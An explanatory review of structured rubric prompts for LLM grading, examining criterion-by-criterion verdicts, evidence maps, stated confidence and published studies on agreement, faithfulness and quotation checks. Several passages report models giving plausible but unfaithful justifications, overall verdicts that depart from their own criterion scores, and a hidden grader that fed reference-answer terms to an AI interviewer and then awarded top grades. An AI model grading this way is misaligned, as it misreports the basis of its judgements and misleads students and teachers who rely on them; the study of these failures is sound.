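# Structured rubric prompts and evidence maps in LLM grading: do they make judgements more transparent, or only make confidence scores look more reliable?

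## What a structured grading prompt asks for, and what would count as transparency

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. In LLM grading, someone gives the model a piece of work, usually with the question and a rubric (a list of criteria that good work should meet), and the model returns an assessment. The prompt is the written instruction that accompanies the work.

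Universities are exploring AI as a way to relieve pressure on markers, according to *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026), an article about a study in which AI tools gave higher marks on average than people did. Exam bodies in England have less freedom, because the exams regulator, Ofqual (2026), holds that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks breaks its rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the regulator, Williamson (2026) sees promise in using AI for quality assurance within those rules. For example, a model could mark alongside a human, and a large gap between the two marks would send the script for review.

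Software developers use the same technique to score what other models write. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source grading framework of the same name, describes LLM judges as the default way to evaluate generated text at scale. LLM judges are most appealing for tasks where no program can check the answer exactly.

The simplest prompts name a role and ask for a mark. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a study of 761 psychology essays from three UK universities, included a prompt that told the model little more than that it was an experienced examiner at the relevant university. Suppose a similar prompt is used to grade an answer to the science question "Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden one at the same temperature?" The teacher's rubric has four criteria.

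- C1: both spoons are at the same temperature.
- C2: metal conducts heat faster.
- C3: heat leaves the hand.
- C4: the explanation is clear.

A student writes: "Metal is a better conductor so it takes heat from your hand quicker. The wood keeps its warmth."

A model with a plain prompt might return "7/10. Good grasp of conduction, but your last sentence could be clearer." (This output and the structured one below are invented.) The teacher cannot tell from this comment why the student lost three marks. The student may have lost them for vagueness or for never saying that the spoons are equally warm, or the model may just tend to give decent short answers a 7.

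### The four requirements

A structured grading prompt specifies the criteria, the evidence that the model must cite and the format of the output. The kind discussed here has four requirements.

A structured grading prompt requires a separate verdict on each rubric criterion, such as met, partly met or not met. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that a model judging several qualities together tends to conflate them, so that fluent writing, for instance, raises the accuracy verdict. Their framework sends each criterion to the model in a separate call. Separate verdicts also let a developer measure which criteria the model judges badly.

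It requires an evidence map, a table that links each criterion to the passages of the student's work cited for the verdict. A teacher who doubts a verdict can then go straight to the words in question. (In research synthesis "evidence map" has another meaning: a chart of which questions the existing studies cover and where the gaps are.)

A structured grading prompt requires a stated confidence, which is the model's own report, in words or as a number, of how sure it is. Williamson explains that accurate confidence estimates would let an exam board direct human checking to the marks most likely to be wrong, but warns that the confidence current systems report is not always accurate. A developer can't simply use the probability that the model assigns to its next word instead, because that measures how likely the word is to follow and is weak evidence of whether the resulting statement is true.

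The prompt also forbids the model from outputting a numerical grade or overall mark. In mpt.solutions' *Grading Written Answers with an LLM, Properly*, a developer calls asking for a grade the most common mistake in LLM grading, because it yields "a number with no audit trail" and no consistency across runs. In that developer's design, the model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and ordinary code computes the score from weights set by the instructor. The ban may also help when a person is responsible for the final mark, because a reviewer who sees no figure from the model is less exposed to anchoring, the pull of a figure one has already seen. Williamson lists anchoring among the risks of having humans review machine-generated marks.

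For the spoon answer, a structured output might look like this.

| Criterion | Verdict | Passage cited | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: same temperature | Not met | "The wood keeps its warmth." | 70% |
| C2: metal conducts faster | Met | "Metal is a better conductor" | 95% |
| C3: heat leaves the hand | Met | "it takes heat from your hand quicker" | 95% |
| C4: clear explanation | Partly met | "The wood keeps its warmth." | 60% |

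This gives the teacher much more to work with than 7/10. Both of the less favourable verdicts cite the second sentence, which does read as if the wooden spoon were warmer, the misconception C1 is meant to catch. The teacher may still disagree, since the question says the temperatures are equal and the student may have taken that as given, but the disagreement is now about how to read a specific sentence.

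### A published prompt

The University of Zurich publishes in full a grading prompt that combines several of these requirements. The model takes the role of a university professor and receives the question, the rubric and the student's answer. For each rubric item, it must return arguments for and against the answer, a number from 0.0 to 1.0 for the share of points earned, and a list of key phrases copied exactly from the answer so they can be highlighted in the text. If one side has no arguments, the model should return "None" rather than invent any. It must also not apply one rubric item's requirements to another.

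So the Zurich prompt asks for a form of criterion verdict and something close to an evidence map. It doesn't ask the model to state its confidence, and it requires a number for every item rather than banning numbers. Its weakness is the scale, which has eleven levels, but the descriptions of the nine between 0.0 and 1.0 are identical except for the figures. Neither the model nor a teacher checking it can tell from the prompt what separates 0.3 from 0.4. On C4 of the spoon answer, a model could give sensible arguments, highlight "keeps its warmth" and return either 0.4 or 0.6, and nobody could show from the prompt that either figure was wrong.

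Rao and Callison-Burch made the opposite choice in their default prompt for yes-or-no criteria. Its output format consists of a verdict (met, unmet or cannot assess) and an explanation of one or two sentences that cites the submission. Code does the arithmetic afterwards. The model doesn't state its confidence here either, although "cannot assess" lets it avoid choosing between met and unmet when, for example, an attachment is missing.

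The University of Zurich's *prompt library* claims that its approach "ensures consistent and fair grading", but no prompt can ensure that. A prompt can instruct a model to grade consistently, but we have to measure the marks to find out whether it does.

### Three meanings of "transparent"

Someone who calls a structured grader transparent could be making any of three claims. Each needs its own test, and a grader can pass one while failing the others.

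- A reader can check the output. For this the teacher needs only the table and the student's answer: are the quoted words there, and do they bear on the criterion? Nobody has to know anything about the model.
- The stated reasons produced the verdict. Reading the table cannot settle this, however carefully the teacher reads. Someone has to change the input and watch the verdict. If two irrelevant sentences added to the spoon answer turned C4 from partly met to met, then something that the table never mentioned was affecting the verdict.
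- The confidence shows where the errors lie. One table cannot settle this either. It takes many verdicts whose correctness is already known, to see whether those at 95% are right about 95% of the time (calibration) and whether wrong verdicts tend to carry lower figures than right ones (discrimination).

The UK government's framework, which Williamson follows, distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means communicating appropriate information about an AI system to the relevant people, such as when and for what purpose it is in use. Explainability is the extent to which those people can access, interpret and understand the system's decision-making. A school could go some way towards transparency by telling students that a model helped to mark their work. The evidence map appears to contribute to explainability, but it does so only if the second claim in the list holds.

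One objection is that this asks more of machines than of people. Human markers cannot fully and faithfully explain how they reached a mark, and Williamson discusses an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that deep neural networks are not substantially more opaque than humans. Williamson also sets out the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's reply that this comparison leaves out institutions. Courts have procedures meant to neutralise the biases and other weaknesses of individual judges. Exam boards similarly train markers on common scripts and monitor their marks. Maclure's reply seems right. If institutions can tolerate opaque markers because other people catch the mistakes, they might also tolerate a grader that cannot faithfully explain itself, provided that its output really is easy to check or its confidence scores identify its errors.

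### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard vocabulary for the second claim comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Their example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful is a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on human-written explanations, produces text to explain it. The second component learns to write what a person would write, and nothing guarantees that its text matches how the first component decided. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

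When a model grades an essay, it can easily give a convincing but unfaithful justification. OpRaise found that AI marks rose with the length of an essay and the range of its vocabulary, while human marks hardly did. Suppose a model gives a long essay a high mark and justifies it by praising the argument. If the mark was high because of the length, the justification is unfaithful, even if it convinces every reader and the argument is good. A justification can also be faithful but unconvincing. A teacher would consider "C2 is met because the answer contains the word 'conductor'" a poor reason, but if that is how the model decided, it is more useful to know than a convincing reason the model didn't use.

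There is reason to expect LLM explanations to favour plausibility over faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training models on human ratings of their answers, as developers usually do, may work against faithful explanation, and that most evaluations of such explanations look at plausibility. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework requires an explanation for every verdict, as a remedy for opacity, but they also describe LLM explanations as post-hoc rationalisations that cannot replace human review. These positions are compatible if the explanation is meant to help a reviewer check the verdict rather than to report how the model reached it.

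Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, following Jacovi and Goldberg. The paper adds that a proper check must be able to refute the explanation, which a reader's sense that it sounds right cannot do. Researchers have not settled how best to run such a check. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions drawn from these measures can vary across tasks and models.

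### Reliability and validity

Verdicts, as distinct from the explanations given for them, can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently a marker gives the same work the same verdict when grading it again. Validity is how far the verdict measures what the rubric is meant to measure. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), who run AI-assisted writing assessments for schools, give the extreme example of an AI that simply measures essay length. Its verdicts would be highly reproducible, but a human marker looks for something much broader.

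OpRaise documented a milder version of this with three models current in early 2026. Each model re-marked a sample of 100 essays over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Yet the three models' combined mark fell in the same degree band as the human mark for only 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The models also bunched their marks towards the middle, on average marking an essay several points lower if a human had given it 75 and several points higher if a human had given it 50.

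Low agreement with humans does not prove low validity, because the human marks are themselves flawed. The link with length and vocabulary is more direct evidence of low validity, though the effects were mostly small. The re-marking figures do show that a teacher who runs a grader twice and gets the same mark has learned very little about whether that mark is right.

### Measuring agreement when markers disagree

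Studies of grading often report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is one minus the ratio of two totals. The first total is the sum of the squared differences between two markers' grades for each piece of work, so a two-grade gap counts four times as much as a one-grade gap. The second is the sum expected by chance if each marker's grades were shuffled at random among the pieces of work. If the first total is 12 and the second is 40, QWK is 1 − 12/40 = 0.7. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

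In the OpRaise study, agreement (QWK) between the combined AI marks and the human marks was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan. Agreement between any two of the models was above 0.74. Because the models' marks were closer to one another than to the human marks, agreement from a second model is weaker evidence than it appears.

Whether 0.61 is a good figure depends on how well human markers agree with each other, and on essays they often agree only moderately. OpRaise judged the Cambridge figure close to the agreement one would expect between two humans, and the other two figures lower. According to Williamson, it makes sense to speak of a marker's accuracy when a question has one objectively right mark. Other questions may have a range of legitimate marks. An exam board can declare one of these definitive, usually the principal examiner's, but a marker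 who gives a different mark is then disagreeing with the examiner, not being inaccurate.

Human disagreement limits how well a model can score, but a model can still agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that two people asked which of two pieces of creative writing is better agree about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each person finds it 92% of the time, independently of everyone else. Two people would then agree about 85% of the time, while a judge who was always right would agree with a person 92% of the time. On the same assumptions, the AI judges would be right 88–89% of the time, which is good but below the human 92%. If the AI and the humans share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, their agreement overstates how often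 either is right.

The spoon rubric contains both kinds of criterion. Almost every teacher would agree that the student met C2. On C1, some will say that the student had to state that the temperatures are equal, and others that the question had already stated it. Suppose 60% of teachers choose "not met" and 40% choose "met". If a model returns "not met" with 90% confidence, a teacher picked at random has only a 60% chance of agreeing, and no improvement in the model can raise that to 90%. To judge whether a confidence figure is right, we first have to specify whose verdict counts as correct.

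## Splitting the rubric into criteria: whether grades improve and whether the verdict follows from them

A developer can get verdicts on the four criteria of the spoon rubric in several ways. The cheapest is to put the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for all four verdicts in one reply. Another is to call the model once per criterion, so that the verdict on C4 cannot depend on the verdict on C2. The developer can also add a step before scoring in which the model only records what the answer contains that is relevant to the rubric, such as a remark about conduction or a claim about temperature. A later call scores the answer using that record.

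Splitting the rubric requires extra calls, which take time and money. It doesn't guarantee the benefits the developer hopes for, which are more accurate grades and an overall verdict that a teacher can trace back to the criteria.

### Extracting before scoring

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extracts the relevant parts of a student's answer before scoring it. One of its tasks asks students to draw a conclusion from an experiment on stretching plastics and to suggest two improvements. A valid conclusion earns 3 points with two improvements and 2 points with one. The first LLM call fills in a fixed form with the student's conclusion, whether it is valid, which improvements the student proposed and how many. The second call receives the form, the rubric and the original answer, and returns a score.

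In the paper's example, a student suggests stating what kind of plastic each sample was and how much weight is on each clamp. The form lists only the weight, and the score is 2. A teacher who thinks the kind of plastic should count can see that the student missed the third point because the form left it out.

Wang and colleagues compared this grader with a single call that returned only a score. The 6,656 student responses were short answers in science, biology and English, and essays of about 350 words. The figures below are agreement with human scores (QWK), first for the single call and then with extraction.

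| Responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.150 → 0.261 |
| Biology | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.087 → 0.063 |
| English | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.354 → 0.447 |
| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.193 |

Agreement rose in nine of the twelve cases. Two of the three falls were in biology, where the rubric amounts to counting key elements and extraction has little to add. The paper emphasises the gains for small models, and the 8B model's 74% rise in science is indeed the largest in relative terms. But that rise ends at 0.261, which is too low for any real use. In absolute terms the 70B model gained most, on the essays. Exact agreement is also less flattering than QWK in places: for GPT-4o on the essays it fell from 28.0% to 26.9%. (The paper's text has it rising by 26.9%, apparently confusing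 the new figure with the change.)

The forms contain errors. Two annotators checked 258 science responses and found that the model had correctly judged whether there was a valid conclusion in 90% of them, but had correctly counted the improvements to the experiment's design in only 72%. The scoring call also receives the original answer, so it can correct such mistakes, but this also means its score need not follow from the form.

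It's unclear how much of the gain comes from the structure. The single-call grader had to score immediately, whereas the extraction pass let the model work through the answer first. Simply telling the model to think before scoring might have achieved some of the same gain. None of the three models was a reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and may do much of this extraction without being told to.

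### When splitting did worse

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested five grading methods on four sets of expert-graded responses:

- PERSUADE: 235 school essays, scored from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench: 596 AI replies to harmful requests. Three people judged whether each reply went along with the request.
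- BioTAQ: 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with its own checklist of 1 to 22 items.
- TwistDNA: logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, scored from 0 to 6.

The simplest method put the experts' rubric into one prompt. Two methods split the work. In "criteria decomposition", a model turned the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and an optimiser chose their weights using 85 synthetic responses. In "list of items", the grader made one yes-or-no call per item, and code added up the results. (The remaining two methods rewrote the prompt instead, one by having a model elaborate the rubric and the other by an automatic search for better wording.)

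This table shows the average distance from the expert score, first for the single rubric and then for the split version. The distances are rescaled to make the four sets comparable, and lower is better.

| Model | PERSUADE, decomposition | HarmBench, decomposition | BioTAQ, list of items | TwistDNA, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |
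| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |

Decomposition increased the error for every model on both sets where RAND tried it, and Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their headline figure, an error reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric with weaker baseline graders, not with decomposition. On HarmBench, decomposition also beat the baseline with four of the five models.

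These results are weaker evidence against splitting than they seem. In the decomposition tests, a model derived the criteria from a rubric for one overall score, so they were not the experts' own. The weights came from synthetic responses, and Dev and colleagues suspect the weights fitted those responses too closely to work on real ones. On HarmBench, it's hard to see what there was to split, since people had answered one question about each reply.

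A teacher's rubric with four criteria is closer to BioTAQ, where the experts worked from checklists. Using one call per item there reduced the error for the three smaller models and increased it slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to handle many criteria in one prompt. That would fit the AutoSCORE results for the 8B model in science and English, but the BioTAQ evidence is weak because it covers only 48 answers and the confidence intervals overlap for all five models, though only barely for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On TwistDNA, the same method did worse with every model, large or small.

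### Twenty-seven prompts at three universities

Both of those studies used models from 2024 and early 2025. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested newer ones on real coursework, the same 761 psychology essays as in the OpRaise study. They varied three parts of the prompt:

- the rubric: none, short grade boundaries with the names of the criteria, or the full text;
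- information about grades: none, the share of essays in each grade, or those shares plus an instruction not to bunch marks in the middle;
- the scoring strategy: give a mark directly, assess the essay criterion by criterion before giving a mark, or choose a degree class and then a mark within it.

Combining these in every possible way gives 27 prompts. Each of three models marked a sample of 153 essays with all 27, and the researchers measured root-mean-squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference from the human mark. In the criterion-by-criterion strategy, the model worked through the criteria in a single reply, so the study tests the instruction to split the rubric, not the use of separate calls.

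Gemini 3 Flash was the most sensitive to the prompt, with an RMSE between 8.6 and 11.9 marks out of 100. It was more accurate when it scored criterion by criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 10.5 to 11.7 and did best when it chose the degree class first. GPT-5.4 stayed between 8.8 and 9.5, and no part of the prompt had a clear effect on its accuracy.

The full rubric helped none of the models, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. The best overall prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric. Stating the share of essays in each grade cut those two models' average error by about half a mark. The instruction not to bunch marks didn't improve any model's accuracy.

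Surprisingly, the grader does best without the rubric, possibly because the human markers don't apply it literally either. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced assessors in the same department interpreted the same criteria differently. If so, a model that followed the written rubric closely would agree less with the human marks, and its level of agreement would not show whether its verdicts had become more or less valid.

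No prompt was reliably good everywhere. When the researchers ranked the 27 prompts separately at each university, the correlations between universities ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median of about zero. Some of this is probably noise, because only 27 Cambridge essays and 32 from Nottingham had complete marks. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, an earlier poster on the same experiment by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), reports that at one university the best combination of model and prompt had an RMSE of 5.84 and the worst 10.94. Giving every essay the average mark would have given an RMSE of 6.95. The best combination didn't use criterion-by-criterion scoring at any of the three universities. Picking the extremes from so many combinations exaggerates the gap between them, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer can't assume that a prompt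 that worked elsewhere will work on local essays.

### Holistic and analytic scoring

In essay scoring, a holistic rubric gives one overall score, while an analytic rubric gives separate scores for traits such as organisation or grammar. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on almost 40,000 essays. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a QWK of 0.60 on a holistic set, but only 0.41 on the analytic set with three traits and 0.32 on the one with six.

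The holistic and analytic sets also differ in their writers and scales, so comparing them can't show whether models judge a whole essay better than its parts. American school students wrote the holistic set, and people learning English wrote most of the analytic ones. To isolate the effect of splitting the rubric, someone would have to score the same essays both ways.

The comparisons within each set are more informative. Kucia and colleagues gave the models either the full rubric or a short prompt with little more than the scale and any trait names. On the holistic set, the full rubric helped all five models, raising the best one from 0.53 to 0.60. On the three-trait set, all five did better with the short prompt. On the six-trait set, two models did better with each version and the fifth tied. So adding detail to each criterion can make a split rubric worse. Similarly, RAND found that GPT-4.1's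 error rose from 0.098 to 0.436 when a model elaborated the HarmBench rubric.

Clearer criteria can also produce a misleading improvement. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the rubrics of three benchmarks without seeing the human labels. The five LLM judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. In Corsi and colleagues' study, too, the three models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human markers least. If several models converge after a developer rewrites a criterion, that alone does not show that their grading has improved.

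There is still a good reason to use analytic scoring even if it doesn't improve overall accuracy: it makes biases in particular traits easier to correct. Kucia and colleagues found that models marked grammar and conventions consistently more harshly than people did, and that a very small set of human-marked essays was often enough to detect this. If the grammar score is half a point too low on average, the developer can add half a point to it and leave the other traits alone. With only an overall score, the developer couldn't tell why it was too low.

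### Measuring whether the verdict follows from the criteria

When a grader returns four criterion verdicts and an overall verdict, nothing in the way a model generates text ensures that the overall verdict follows from the four, though a teacher will naturally read it that way. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, proposed a test called schematic adherence, which measures how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts its own criterion scores can explain.

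They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. An LLM judge compares a system's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gives an overall verdict. Each of these six judgements becomes a score from 1 to 5. A regression finds the weights that best predict the overall verdict *o* from the five criterion scores *f*:

o = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + b₃f₃ + b₄f₄ + b₅f₅ + e

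Here each *b* is a weight and *e* is whatever the prediction misses. The share of variation that the criteria explain is

R² = 1 − (sum of e²) / (sum of (o − average o)²)

If the squared differences between the verdicts and their average add up to 50, and the squared prediction errors add up to 13, then R² is 1 − 13/50 = 0.74, and 26% of the variation is unexplained. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, which allows for rules such as "style counts only if the answer is correct", and kept whichever version fit better.

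GPT-4o-mini did best, with 26% unexplained, followed by GPT-3.5-Turbo with 45%. The open-weight model QwQ-32B left 52% unexplained with reasoning switched on and 60% without. DeepSeek-R1-32B left 71% unexplained with reasoning and between 87% and 90% without. When DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning, knowing all five of its criterion scores would hardly help anyone predict its overall verdict.

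Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow the rubric. But some of the unexplained variation may come from judges following instructions, because the prompt told them to consider how much each criterion should matter for the task. A judge might look only at correctness on half the tasks and only at style on the other half. If the two scores are unrelated and vary equally, a regression with one fixed set of weights leaves half the variation in its verdicts unexplained, even though every verdict follows exactly from a criterion.

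This explanation works only if the criterion scores differ. If correctness and style correlate at 0.93, the same judge would leave just 3.5% unexplained, because switching between two nearly identical scores hardly changes the verdict. Feuer and colleagues report correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If those correlations hold for individual judgements, and not only for rankings of whole systems, changing weights can't account for much.

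Another possible cause is that the software sometimes failed to read the judges' replies. In the two settings behind DeepSeek's worst figures, it could not extract about 13% and 17% of the criterion scores and recorded ties instead. Those ties add noise, but not nearly enough to reduce a good fit to 10%. With GPT-4o-mini, the software failed on fewer than one score in a thousand, yet a quarter of the variation was still unexplained.

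A better reason for caution is that all these judges are old models. The results show that a model can write out a rubric assessment and then give a verdict that departs from it, but not how often current models do this. Anyone running a grader that returns both a verdict on each criterion and an overall verdict can repeat the regression on a few hundred pieces of work.

A good fit would not prove that the criteria produced the verdict, because a model that formed an overall impression first and then chose criterion scores to match would also get an R² close to 1. Averages can also hide individual verdicts that don't follow from the criteria. When Feuer and colleagues turned the individual judgements into a ranking of systems, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. That might reassure someone comparing systems, but the criteria may explain much less of the single verdict a student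 receives.

### The halo effect and totals computed by code

The correlations between criteria raise a different worry, the halo effect, in which a general impression or one striking quality influences judgements of qualities that should be separate. A teacher who likes a student's fluent style may also mark the facts generously. If a model does this, its four criterion verdicts repeat a single judgement.

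High correlations alone don't prove a halo effect, because better work is often better in every respect. Feuer and colleagues found the correlations above 0.93 across systems ranging from OPT-125m, a tiny language model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. A system that can barely write a coherent paragraph will lose on correctness, completeness and style alike. The prompt also linked correctness and conciseness directly, because its instructions for both stated that short answers typically score higher. Even so, correlations this high are suspicious in a rubric that includes both completeness and conciseness, which usually conflict. The prompt explicitly instructed the judge not to mix criteria.

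One way to separate the two explanations is to have people score the same work on the same criteria, preferably using pieces of similar overall quality. If scores on different criteria correlate at 0.6 for people and 0.93 for the model, a halo effect probably accounts for some of the difference, though careless marking by people would also lower their correlation.

Separate calls can help because the model no longer sees its earlier verdicts when making the next. But every call still includes the whole answer, so fluent prose can influence all of them. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score one criterion at a time, the scores changed dramatically while the ranking of systems stayed largely the same. That may not matter to someone choosing between systems, but it matters a lot to a teacher marking against a fixed standard, because the same student could get a different grade depending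 on how the model is called.

If code computes the total, the total always follows from the criterion verdicts. With one point for each criterion met and half a point for each one partly met, the spoon answer gets 2.5 out of 4, and anyone can check the sum. The developer has to write down any exceptions, such as a rule that an answer showing the temperature misconception cannot get more than half marks. A model giving an overall verdict might apply such a rule to some answers and not to others.

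Code does not correct a halo effect, however, and this effect removes one of the main benefits of combining separate scores. Suppose each of four criterion scores is typically wrong by one point, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The typical error in their average is √((1 + 3ρ)/4) points. If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), this is 0.5, because they partly cancel. If ρ = 0.9, it is 0.96, so the four scores together are hardly more accurate than one.

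### Narrow criteria and expert judgement

The quality of a total computed by code therefore depends on how well the model judges each criterion. Models can judge narrow criteria well. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in second-language teaching, compared LLM judges with people on 875 separate criteria from 48 tasks. The best judge, DeepSeek V3.2 with a reference answer, agreed with the human verdict 91.1% of the time. Its kappa (the unweighted form of QWK, used for verdicts that have no order) was 0.746. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement, presumably because most of the criteria received the same verdict. The result is still good, but the 91.1% figure overstates it because it includes agreement expected by chance.

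Much stronger models do far worse when the question calls for an expert's overall judgement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

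The comparison may underestimate both sides. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable used few tokens and apparently had no web search. *TASTE* didn't test whether splitting the judgement into criteria would help. But Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same research question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. On 74 pairs that addressed different questions, Fable 5 did better, at 69%. If models are giving one consideration too much weight, separate criteria might help, provided someone can name the other considerations and the model can judge them.

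## Requiring quoted evidence: what a citation check can establish

A teacher can see from separate verdicts what the model decided about each criterion, but not which of the student's words each decision is based on. The evidence map is meant to show this by attaching a quotation to every verdict. The quotation's value as evidence depends on which of four questions someone has answered about it.

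- Existence: do the quoted words appear in the work? Software can settle this by searching the text.
- Relevance: do the words bear on the criterion? This takes a reader who understands the criterion.
- Support: do the words justify the verdict? This also takes a reader, who may need to look at the rest of the work.
- Cause: did the words produce the verdict? As with any stated reason, only an experiment can settle this.

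Each question is harder to answer than the one before. Suppose a model returns "met" for C1 of the spoon rubric (both spoons are at the same temperature) and cites "The wood keeps its warmth." The student did write those words, so the quotation passes the existence check. It's also relevant, since it concerns the temperature of a spoon. But it reads as if the wooden spoon were warmer, which contradicts the verdict. The structured output shown earlier cited the same sentence for "not met", where it fits. Software that only checks whether the quoted words appear in the student's answer would approve both citations.

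### Checking that the words exist

The strictest existence check accepts a quotation only if it matches part of the work character for character. This rejects some accurate quotations, because models change capitals or punctuation when they copy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used a more tolerant check. They had 14 models answer 222 questions from four sets of clinical guidelines and support every claim with a verbatim quotation. Their software accepted exact matches, matches that differed only in case, symbols or formatting, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle.

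Claude Opus 5 copied 99.5% of its quotations exactly, and Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all of them exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, copied only 45% exactly. The tolerant check accepted another 24%, but nearly a third still failed. So with a strong current model, invented quotations should be rare enough that a developer can send each one back or show it to the reviewer.

Each tolerance creates a problem in grading. Software that ignores spelling differences would miss places where a model silently corrected the student's spelling, which matters if spelling is one of the criteria. Allowing ellipses is worse, because a model could quote "Metal … keeps its warmth" from the spoon answer, which uses only the student's words, in order, but reverses their meaning. Limiting an ellipsis to a single sentence would rule out this quotation. A minimum length is also useful, because the single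 word "heat" occurs in the answer but gives a teacher almost no evidence about C3.

The check should also establish whether the quoted words are the student's own. The spoon question contains the phrase "at the same temperature", so a student who begins by repeating the question will also write that phrase, and a model could cite it as evidence for C1. Software can compare each quotation with the question and any source text, and flag overlap for a person to review.

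Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, found a version of this problem in exams that students took by typing to an AI interviewer. A second, hidden model tracked the rubric and graded. Students were supposed to earn credit only for ideas they had introduced themselves, but the grader enforced this rule inconsistently. It gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, while a different model that re-graded the finished transcripts gave that grade to only 2.

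When the original model regraded the finished transcripts, it also disagreed with its earlier grades about two-thirds of the time, so the choice of model wasn't the main cause. To isolate the fault, Challen and Zilles simulated a student who knew all the answers but never volunteered them. The hidden grader included terms from the reference answer in its guidance for the interviewer, then gave the student the top grade, and every phrase the student typed would have passed an existence check.

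### Real quotations that don't support the verdict

Zhang and colleagues also compared how often claims had a verbatim quotation with how often the quotations fully supported them. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The share of fully supported claims was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the best model. An LLM judged support, and it agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases (kappa 0.86 and 0.81).

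The quotations partly supported most of the claims that fell short. In one example, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks' gestation. The quotation covered the aspirin and the dose but not when to start. Another model then searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read and found enough additional evidence to raise the share of supported claims to 85.1%. Most of the claims therefore had a basis in the source, but Opus 5 had quoted too little of it.

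These were clinical answers, where a claim can contain several facts. A verdict on a narrow criterion such as C2 needs less support, so the gap there is probably smaller. But a criterion such as "explains the cause and gives two examples" has several parts, like the aspirin claim, and one quotation won't cover them all. A developer can ask for a quotation for each part. Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to support every point helped most of them somewhat but didn't close the gap.

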